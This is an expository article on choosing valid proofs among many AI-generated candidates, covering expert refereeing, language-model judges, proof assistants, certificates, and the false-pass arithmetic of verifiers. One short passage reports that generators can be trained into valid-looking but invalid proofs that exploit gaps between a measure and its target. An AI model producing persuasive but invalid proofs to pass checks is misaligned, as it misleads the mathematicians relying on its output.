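# Choosing correct proofs when there are too many to check

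## Background: proofs, candidates and the ways of checking them

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows a statement is true, provided that every step is valid. For most of the history of mathematics, proofs were scarce because finding one could take a skilled person years, while reading it usually took less work. AI systems now write proofs in hours, some with errors that are hard to see, so the work has shifted towards picking the correct proofs from many that look competent.

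Suppose a mathematician asks such a system for a hundred attempts at proving one open statement and has a hundred documents the next morning. Each is thirty pages long, cites plausible literature and ends with the statement. A specialist needs perhaps two working days to read one properly, so reading them all would take two hundred working days, most of a year. At most a few are right, possibly none, and it is hard to tell which from their first pages. Each document is a *candidate proof*, a proposed proof whose correctness nobody has yet established. A candidate is *valid* if it proves the statement and *invalid* otherwise, even if a competent reader could repair it in an afternoon.

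### What a proof is

David Hilbert gave an exact definition of proof in logic about a century ago. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates it: a proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last statement is the theorem. For example, if the sequence contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the writer may add "n is even". Checking a proof requires no insight, because a computer can look for each statement among the axioms or find the two earlier statements it follows from. A proof in a logical language that allows such a check is a *formal proof*.

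Hardly any mathematician writes this way. Journals print *natural-language proofs*, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose and deliberately leave out steps. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen (2023) describes them as messages from one mathematician to others that would be too long for anyone to take in if they included every step. Phrases such as "it is easy to see that" leave a step to the reader, and what counts as easy depends on the writer. Omitted steps can contain serious errors.

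With both kinds, a critic can always ask for more detail. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced that the Peano axioms, the standard rules for the arithmetic of whole numbers, contradict one another. Almost nobody believed it, but the matter could be settled by examining his argument. Klowden and Tao (2026) recount in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that critics pointed to a subtle flaw, and that Nelson accepted the point and withdrew the claim.

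### Why a true conclusion is not enough

Many mathematical questions have a final answer, which makes them easy to grade. For example, to grade a reply giving the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, a program can compare it with the correct answer, 1, without checking the working.

Comparing the last lines of candidate proofs doesn't help choose between them, because the question already states the conclusion and all hundred candidates end with it. They differ only in their reasoning, and invalid reasoning can reach a true conclusion. For example, cancelling the two 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but cancelling the 6s in 36/64 gives 3/4, when the true value is 9/16.

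Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. The statement is true, and mathematicians have since proved it by other means, so a grader who checked only Kempe's conclusion would have given him full marks. One journal editor told Greiffenhagen that the difficult cases are papers by very good mathematicians where everybody correctly believes the statement but the proof fails "in a really deep and subtle way".

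Whether a proof is correct matters because, with an open problem, nobody knows if the statement is true, and the proof is the only reason to believe it. AI makes the distinction between a true statement and a correct proof more pressing. Klowden and Tao observe that models can increasingly guess the answer to very complex questions without having anything that resembles a proof. A system's good record on final answers is therefore weaker evidence about its proofs than it looks.

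### Generators and verifiers

A *generator* is a system that writes candidate proofs. The generators that matter at present are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration sharply critical of AI companies. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao, one of the signatories, reports that they still granted that the models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. The models are also fast. OpenAI says the 722 papers it released in October 2026 took an average of three hours of model work per result, a figure Benjamin Friedman cites in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts.

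Training can reward generators for proofs that look valid but are not. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, and is therefore unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure.

A *verifier* is anything that passes or rejects a candidate. It can err by passing an invalid proof or rejecting a valid one. Three kinds are in use, and they differ a good deal in the resources they need and in which invalid proofs they pass.

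The oldest way to check a proof is to have an expert read it. Greiffenhagen's interviewees, mostly journal editors, estimated that one paper takes eight to ten hours on average. Some had spent fifty hours on a paper, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. An expert can also notice that a theorem is trivial, already known, or an answer to the wrong question. Experts tend to miss flaws in passages that look routine, because they read those fastest.

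A *language-model judge* is a language model asked to decide whether a natural-language proof is valid. It uses computing time but none of the specialist's time, so it can easily be run on all hundred candidates. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. But the judge's verdict is also generated text and isn't guaranteed to be correct. If the judge tends to make the same errors as the model that generated the proof, it may well accept the same false step.

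The remaining kind is the proof checker, which is part of a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. People or AI systems write formal proofs in this software, and a small core program, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects each one. The laborious part has always been *formalization*, the translation of ordinary mathematics into the formal language. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. The conjecture says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges in a grocer's shop. In December 2020 Peter Scholze proposed a formalization, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, to make sure that a proof was correct, and according to Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, the team finished in July 2022.

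The effort needed to formalize a proof has fallen so fast that figures from early 2026 are already out of date. In March, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it. In September, Anthropic announced an AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales reports took 11 days and came to 13 million lines of Lean. By November, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to formalize their own papers.

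A proof checker rarely misses a faulty step, though Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) acknowledges that Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false statement through. A checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, a property known as *statement fidelity*. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. This assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. If a translator lets them start at 0, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a solution, and the checker will correctly certify that the translated statement is false. A passed check also does not show that the original prose argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, stress that an AI system can change the meaning of an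 argument when translating it into Lean, so the formal proof may pass even though the original is wrong.

### Refereeing before AI

Expert readers were scarce well before machines began to write proofs. Mathematics papers are long and specialized, and one editor told Greiffenhagen that for some, "maybe five people in the world" can follow all the details. Most journals ask for only one report on correctness, because even one is hard to get and a second would waste effort.

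The number of papers has also grown faster than the number of people able to judge them. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, traces how the leading journals responded. From the early 2000s, they began asking a senior figure for a quick opinion on whether a result would be important *if* correct. They sent only the papers that passed this step to someone, often younger, to check whether the result was correct.

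Even referees seldom read a proof line by line. They look for the few crucial steps, spend their time there and trust the parts that look standard. Mathematicians disagree about how much more checking a referee should do. In the comments on *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about AI and the shortage of willing referees, one reader called checking the proofs paramount, while another had always thought it was not part of the job, except for major problems. In extreme cases refereeing has failed. *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018), the notes for a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians, mentions a proof, apparently Hales's original one of the Kepler conjecture, that took seven years "not to be completely refereed". The formal version still took three years.

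Trust in authors is much of the reason this worked as well as it did. Papers by authors with a long record of sound work are read less closely than papers by unknown authors. One of Greiffenhagen's editors thought the process would break down if every paper had to meet the stricter standard. But Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who took up proof assistants after mistakes in his own work had gone unnoticed for years, warned that a hard technical argument from a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments known to be correct. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* quotes the remark.

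Machine-written candidates upset this economy, I think it is fair to say, more than their number alone would suggest.

A language model has no career at risk and no record of sound papers in a particular area, so readers can't use its reputation to judge a proof. They also can't rely on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument, the impression an experienced reader forms before checking any step. Smell works for human proofs because people with poor judgement usually also write proofs with visible defects, but AI systems produce polished text whether or not the mathematics is sound. Tao adds that human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show a reader where to slow down. A model can leave these out and present the hard step in the same tone as the routine one.

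### From finding proofs to checking them

Tao has described the resulting shift several times in 2026, with growing firmness. In *Terence Tao*, a March interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would follow if millions of AI systems went looking for new scientific regularities. Speaking of science in general, Tao replied that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, much as the internet did for communication, and that the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. Scientists can argue over a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they cannot do this for a thousand papers a day, and Tao said that human reviewers were already overwhelmed.

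The August essay applies it to mathematics, where Tao argues conditionally that if AI tools become reasonably capable at research, mathematics will move from an era of proof scarcity to one of proof abundance. Proofs would then accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably or absorb them. Part of this had already happened. The online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves. By October, Tao had dropped the condition. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a talk, Tao (2026) states that mathematics is now entering the era of proof abundance, but adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even with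 massive computation.

Tao's own essay gives grounds for a reasonable objection to this picture, which is that AI also speeds up verification, through automatic formalization. Where that works well, the bottleneck may shift from checking proofs to understanding them. But it does not yet work everywhere or by default. Only about 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with any Lean code, according to Xena. Somebody also still has to check that each formal statement matches the question it is supposed to answer.

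"Unverifiable" therefore has a practical meaning here. Tao's slides stress that proofs, unlike the products of most disciplines, are objectively verifiable, and AI doesn't change that. A candidate is unverifiable when it needs more checking than is available, because the few people who could read it have no time, and nobody has the resources to formalize it or a judge they would trust with it. This depends on circumstances as much as on the text, and it can change, as it did for the proof of the Kepler conjecture after 20 work-years of formalization. A set of candidates can also be unverifiable when each one could be checked, as with the specialist who could verify any one of the hundred candidates within two days but has no time to verify them all.

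## When checking is easier than finding, and when it is not

Computer scientists have usually treated checking an answer as easier than finding one. They have good reasons for this, but those reasons apply only to answers in a particular form, which thirty pages of mathematical prose do not have.

### Certificates

Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, as a prime in 1644. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it is not prime, but his method did not give any factors. Nobody knew any until Frank Nelson Cole presented two to the American Mathematical Society in 1903, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Cole reportedly said that finding them took him three years of Sundays.

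Every prime factor of this number is one more than a multiple of 134. Someone who knew this and tried such numbers in order would still fail 1,445,579 times before reaching the smaller factor. Cole had ways of narrowing the search, but he still had to search. Anyone who has the two factors can check them by multiplying them on paper, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and no knowledge of how Cole found them.

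The factors are a *certificate*, a short object that lets anyone confirm a result quickly. A kind of yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 2⁶⁷ − 1 have a factor between 2 and 200 million?" is a question of this kind, and 193,707,721 is its certificate.

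The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if someone produces a list of 300 names, a program can check it by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

The definition requires certificates only for "yes" answers. If Facebook contains no such group, there is no list of names to show, and nobody knows of any other short evidence that would always prove the answer is "no".

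### Checking and finding formal proofs

A formal proof is also a certificate, since a program can check it line by line. Even if the program compares each line with every pair of earlier lines, it makes at most about n³ comparisons for a proof of n lines, and far fewer if the author notes which earlier lines each line uses. Modern proof assistants have richer rules, and a short line can sometimes require a long computation, but checking time generally grows modestly with the length of the proof.

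Finding a proof appears to be harder than checking one. The problem of deciding whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is in NP, because the proof is the certificate. It is also *NP-complete*, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The Facebook problem shows why. We can write "this network contains 300 mutual friends" as a formal statement. If the group exists, the statement has a fairly short formal proof, which names the 300 people and checks that every pair are friends. If not, the statement is false and, assuming the axioms are sound, has no proof. A program that could quickly tell whether short proofs exist would therefore quickly solve the Facebook problem, and the same translation works for any other problem in NP. Without a limit on proof length, however, Dean and Naibo (2024) point out in *Artifical Intelligence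 and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether the usual axioms of mathematics prove it.

The P versus NP question is whether fast methods exist for NP-complete problems, and Fortnow still counted it as open on 3 December 2026. If they did exist (P = NP), a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

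Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm formalized in Lean, and OpenAI announced its own refutation the day before. These results have done little to help with practical searches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

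Finding proofs need not always be harder than checking them. Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that settling open questions would stay difficult for computers because of theorems like these. The computer-assisted results they examined came from brute-force search and concerned statements of a simple logical form. The results of 2026 go well beyond that. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that an AI system able to fill in and verify the details of his papers was a long way off, and he now admits that he failed to imagine one that would find the proofs as well.

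The theorems about NP still hold, but they concern the hardest statements of a given length, which may not include the ones mathematicians care about. They also compare finding a formal proof with checking one. When a model writes a prose proof in three hours and a specialist needs two days to read it, checking takes longer than finding. Complexity theory does not rule this out.

### Checking a proof in a few random places

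The specialist could save time on formal proofs by reading only samples. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists discovered that a checker needs to read hardly any of such a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two 'Beautiful' Proof Methods* (2024) describes this period as a reimagining of what a proof could be.

The PCP theorem (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proofs") gives a mechanical way to rewrite a formal proof as a longer, though not enormously longer, text that can be checked by reading a few symbols chosen at random. The number of symbols read stays the same however long the proof is. A correctly rewritten valid proof always passes. If the statement has no valid proof of the permitted length, any submitted text fails with probability at least one half. The chance that such a text passes twenty independent rounds is less than one in a million.

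Sampling works much less well on an ordinary proof. If one line in ten thousand is false, a reader who samples ten lines will find it about once in a thousand attempts. The rewriting avoids this problem by spreading each piece of the proof over the whole text, which early versions did with polynomials. For example, a list of 1,000 numbers can be encoded by finding the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through them and tabulating its values at a million points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at 999 points at most, so changing one number in the list changes at least 999,001 entries in the table, and an entry picked at random will almost certainly be one of them. The full construction adds material that lets the checker test whether the table comes from a polynomial and whether the encoded proof follows the rules of logic.

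The PCP theorem does not help with a hundred candidate proofs written in prose, because its rewriting needs exact symbols and exact rules, which a phrase such as "it is easy to see that" does not supply. Sampling the prose directly does not help either. If the only false step is on one of thirty pages, a reader who picks three pages at random will miss that page nine times out of ten, and may well overlook the error even on the right page. Confirming the error is much easier once somebody has named the faulty step. Someone therefore has to formalize the proof first. But an ordinary proof checker can then go through every line, so the PCP theorem saves only computer time, which the specialist was not short of.

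The proof of the PCP theorem was itself written in prose, and mathematicians had to check it by reading it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding the original proof, even after hearing its authors lecture on it. Irit Dinur later found a better one. Until a better proof is found, Fortnow writes, one sometimes has to trust the authors and other people who have hopefully read the paper.

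### A counterexample that anyone can test

Some results need neither that trust nor a formal proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a single post on X. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn each point of a space into another using only addition and multiplication of its coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is a nonzero constant, the map does not fold or crush space around any point. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map with this property has a polynomial inverse, which takes each point back to where it started.

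Alpöge's map takes a point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first of two things to test is that the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The reader computes nine derivatives, combines them with a standard formula and simplifies the result. Very close to the origin, the map is nearly (z, y, 2x), whose Jacobian determinant is −2. In the full expression, every term containing x, y or z cancels, so the determinant is −2 everywhere. This is tedious by hand, but computer algebra software does it at once.

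The other is that the map sends different points to the same place. For (0, 0, −1/4) the products with x and y vanish, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The coordinates are then:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, which no function can do, so the conjecture is false.

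*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains how to extend the same map to a counterexample in every higher dimension, by adding coordinates and leaving them unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle to check the derivatives, the determinant, the three points, the absence of an inverse and the extension to more dimensions. Their entry is dated 20 July, within about a day of the announcement.

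Finding the map was far harder than checking it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, compares the number of conditions with the number of coefficients that can be adjusted. For a typical map of this degree, more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find the map. Mathematicians could accept the result without knowing how the model had found the map or why it works. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, a geometric explanation followed four days after the announcement.

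The earlier history of the conjecture shows that the form of an answer affects how hard it is to check. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs that each turned out to contain a subtle error. Readers had to search long arguments to find those errors. If the specialist's hundred candidates had been explicit maps rather than proofs, a computer could have tested them all in minutes, and a model that was wrong 99 times would not have been much of a problem.

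### A counterexample that needed specialists

Two months earlier, AI had refuted another famous conjecture, and the checking went quite differently. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, which is only slightly more than n, because the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra part must shrink this way in every arrangement. One of OpenAI's internal models disproved this, as the company announced in May (OpenAI, 2026), by showing that for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

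This is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by plugging in numbers. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement contradicts it, however many unit distances it contains. The arrangements are also far too large to write down. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the companion paper to the proof, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) calculate that δ is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ in their simplified version. With δ that small, the factor gained over n pairs, n^δ, reaches 2 only when n is about 2 to the power 1.6 × 10³⁷. Will Sawin, one of the paper's authors, has improved δ to 0.014, but a factor of 2 still requires about 3 × 10²¹ points.

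A reader has to follow an argument instead. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces these with richer number systems, in which each number has many versions in the ordinary complex plane. If a system contains enough numbers whose absolute value is 1 in every version, then a bounded portion of a suitable grid of its points, projected onto the plane, contains very many pairs one unit apart. A counting argument supplies such numbers. The proof also needs an infinite sequence of systems whose degree grows while another quantity, the root discriminant, stays bounded. Theorems that go back to Golod and Shafarevich show that such sequences exist. To check the proof, a reader must know what the cited theorems require and confirm that the new systems meet those requirements and that the final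 inequality holds.

Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he was familiar with the Golod–Shafarevich construction, and he writes that he was soon convinced. The companion paper, which contains a "human-verified" version of the proof, has nine authors, but they did not each check it independently line by line. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

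The check went well partly because the argument was short. Victor Wang, another of the authors, notes that it fits into a few pages for someone who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. The authors also simplified the argument as they went, after Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. Their colleague Melanie Matchett Wood points out that such a success leaves out all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

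Formalization has since given the disproof a certificate, but a long one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a Lean version of 14,831 lines, which assumes two older theorems. A version by another system, Aleph Prover, has about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two theorems. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof, and in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) Fortnow suspects that it is very large in theoretical computer science.

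### Claims about every case

The Kepler conjecture concerns every possible packing of equal balls, so nobody can prove it by showing a single packing. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of about 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The text reduced the problem to several thousand configurations, and computers checked these by solving about 100,000 optimization problems.

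The *Annals of Mathematics* had twelve referees check Hales's proof. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the journal published it in 2005. They had found no mistake that Hales could not repair, but they ran out of energy before they had checked everything. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. This took 20 work-years, most of which went into removing the referees' remaining 1% doubt.

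Many of the most important theorems are of this kind. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof shows that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a sum of products taken from a square table of numbers. A single family of such sequences would have refuted the claim, but proving it meant ruling out all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Because this leaves a sceptic with no example to test, Anthropic supplied a Lean proof.

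A result has a short check when it amounts to the existence of a finite object that is small enough to write down and that a program can test quickly. Factors, groups of mutual friends and Alpöge's map all qualify. Counterexamples do not always have a short check, as the unit distance problem shows, so the share of counterexamples in a collection such as OpenAI's October release is only a rough guide to how much of it is easy to check. Claims that something never happens, always happens or happens for infinitely many n usually come with no such object to test. One exception is the claim that a number is prime, which means that it has no smaller factors apart from 1. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate.

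Formalization can bring any provable theorem into the checkable group, because "this statement has a formal proof" is a claim that a finite object exists. But someone has to produce that proof, which may run to thousands or millions of lines. Until someone does, choosing among prose proofs depends on the judgement of people or language models.

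## How many wrong proofs a reader meets for each right one

A language-model judge can check all hundred of the specialist's candidate proofs overnight and reject some, so the specialist reads only those that pass. How much time this saves depends on how many invalid proofs pass for each valid one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this ratio in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and argue that verifiers should be judged by it.

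### Counting the readings

Suppose a generator has written 10,000 candidate proofs and 1% of them are valid, so 100 are valid and 9,900 are invalid. The share that is valid is called the *base rate*, p.

A verifier's *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of valid proofs it rejects. Its *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs it rejects, and its *false pass rate*, 1 − TNR, is the share of invalid proofs it passes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proofs are valid. If the FNR is 5%, the verifier passes 95 of the valid proofs. If the TNR is 35.9%, it rejects 3,554 of the invalid proofs and passes 6,346. An expert who reads everything that passes must read 6,441 proofs to find 95 valid ones, or about 68 for each.

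In general, a share p(1 − FNR) of all candidates is valid and passes, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) is invalid and passes. Dividing all the passes by the valid ones gives:

readings per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the valid proof, and the fraction is the number of invalid proofs the expert reads along with it. Before filtering, there are (1 − p)/p invalid proofs for each valid one, which is 99 in this example. The filter multiplies that number by (1 − TNR)/(1 − FNR), here about 0.67, which leaves 67.

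The table shows how many candidates the expert reads for each valid proof at three base rates. The FNR is 5% in every row except the top one, where the expert reads every candidate.

| TNR | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 35.9% | 7 | 68 | 675 |
| 58% | 5 | 45 | 443 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2 | 11.5 |

Nie and colleagues measured the 35.9% and the 58% on 94 solutions to research-level problems. They got the lower figure by polling a language model 16 times about each whole solution, and the higher one with OSVerify, their method of proposing specific errors and checking each one. They deliberately used a fairly weak model to imitate problems beyond the judge's ability. The 99% is hypothetical.

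If each reading takes two working days and the base rate is 1%, the specialist spends 136, 90 and 4 days per valid proof with these three filters. Going from 35.9% to 58% removes a third of the work but still leaves months of reading for each valid proof. The false pass rate has to be about as small as the base rate for the specialist to read only one invalid proof per valid one, so a filter that just achieves this when 1% of candidates are valid won't achieve it when 0.1% are.

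The formula assumes that every reading takes the same effort and that the expert never errs. But an expert may find the fatal step of a bad proof in ten minutes, and then 67 bad proofs would take much less than 134 days to reject. However, the bad proofs that pass a filter probably have the errors that are hardest to see. The formula also counts an almost correct proof as a wasted reading, although the expert may be able to repair it.

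### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the usual score for a verifier, is the share of candidates it judges correctly. On the pile of 10,000, a verifier that rejects everything is right 9,900 times, so it is 99% accurate even though it never finds a valid proof. The verifier in the bottom row of the table is slightly less accurate, with 9,896 correct judgments, but it reduces the expert's work to two readings per valid proof.

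Minimizing the readings per valid proof isn't enough on its own either. A verifier that rejects 99.9% of invalid proofs and 90% of valid ones also leaves about two readings per valid proof, but it passes only 10 of the 100 valid proofs, while the other verifier passes 95.

Nie and colleagues therefore use a *one-sided* objective, which is to maximize the TNR while keeping the FNR at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. It follows an approach to statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The verifier gives each candidate a score, such as the share of 16 judgments that reject it. For a 5% limit, the user then chooses the lowest rejection threshold that still accepts at least 95% of valid proofs.

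How strict that limit should be is debatable. Nie and colleagues want it low because a wrongly rejected proof may be a lost discovery. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, considered false rejections less of a problem, since one can generate more candidates until a correct one passes. If the verifier rejects valid proofs at random, an FNR of 50% only doubles the number of candidates needed, and machine time costs much less than a specialist's. Generating more candidates doesn't help if the verifier rejects the same valid argument every time, perhaps because the argument uses an unfamiliar idea. It also works badly when the generator finds a valid proof only once in many thousands of attempts.

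*QED* (2026) reports that the strict verifier in its system for open problems, also called QED, passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Experts accepted all 17, so they read no invalid proofs. However, the sample is small. Even if 16% of passed proofs were invalid, 17 valid ones in a row would occur about one time in twenty. The 17 are also hardly separate tests, since the system solved only five of its 18 research projects. Nobody measured how many of the 197 rejected candidates were valid, so the FNR is unknown.

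### What the rates are in practice

A base rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic for open problems. The research institute Epoch AI tested five AI systems on such problems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four systems solved none. The share of candidates that are valid is a different measure, but it is zero on any problem that a system cannot solve.

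Test sets for verifiers contain far more valid proofs than this. In the research-level set behind the table, 35 of the 94 solutions (37%) are valid. At that base rate, a reader reads 2.1 proofs for each valid one after polling and 1.7 after OSVerify, so both filters look usable. At a base rate of 1%, those numbers rise to 68 and 45.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) tested models on 888 expert-graded, AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and 21.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of the invalid proofs and 3.6% of the valid ones. If 1% of proofs are valid, the formula gives about 35 accepted proofs to read for each valid one with GPT-5.5 and 65 with Claude, but GPT-5.5 rejects about six times as many valid proofs. Which model is preferable depends on how easily the generator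 could find a rejected valid proof again. These rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed.

The 35.9% in the table is also optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on the same proofs they tested it on. A user with new candidates cannot do this, because nobody yet knows which of them are valid. In a more realistic test, they set thresholds on 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, and applied them to other Putnam solutions. To be reasonably sure of an FNR below 5%, they allowed at most one of the 100 to score above the threshold. But at least two of the 100 had the highest possible score, because all 16 judgments had rejected them. The threshold therefore had to be one that no solution could exceed, and polling rejected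 none of the 58 invalid solutions in the test. Under the same procedure, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58.

The number of proofs someone must read to find a valid one also depends on what counts as valid. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 700 problems listed as open in the Erdős database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the agent's own verifier passed 212 responses, and that people could grade 200 of them as definitely right or wrong. Of those 200, 63 were technically correct, so a reader would go through about three responses for each correct one. Only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant, which raises the number to about fifteen.

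### Drawing more candidates

When valid proofs are rare, generating more candidates produces more of them but does not change the chance that a passed candidate is valid. Ten times as many candidates will contain, on average, ten times as many valid proofs that pass and ten times as many invalid ones, so the number of candidates does not appear in the formula.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what this means for a system that draws N candidates for one problem and submits a random one of those that pass. Let a be the chance that a candidate is both valid and passed, and s the chance that it passes at all. The chance of submitting a valid one is then:

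(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The bracket is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s does not change with N, so it is the ceiling on the success rate. It is also 1 divided by the readings per valid proof. With a base rate of 1%, an FNR of 5% and a TNR of 99%, the system succeeds 9% of the time with 10 candidates, 42% with 100 and 49%, its ceiling, with 1,000. If the TNR is 58% instead, the ceiling is just over 2%.

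Stroebl and colleagues made the same point in 2024 about computer programs filtered by automatic tests. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with hand grading and found a gap between the two at every number of samples. False positives were also more common on harder benchmarks.

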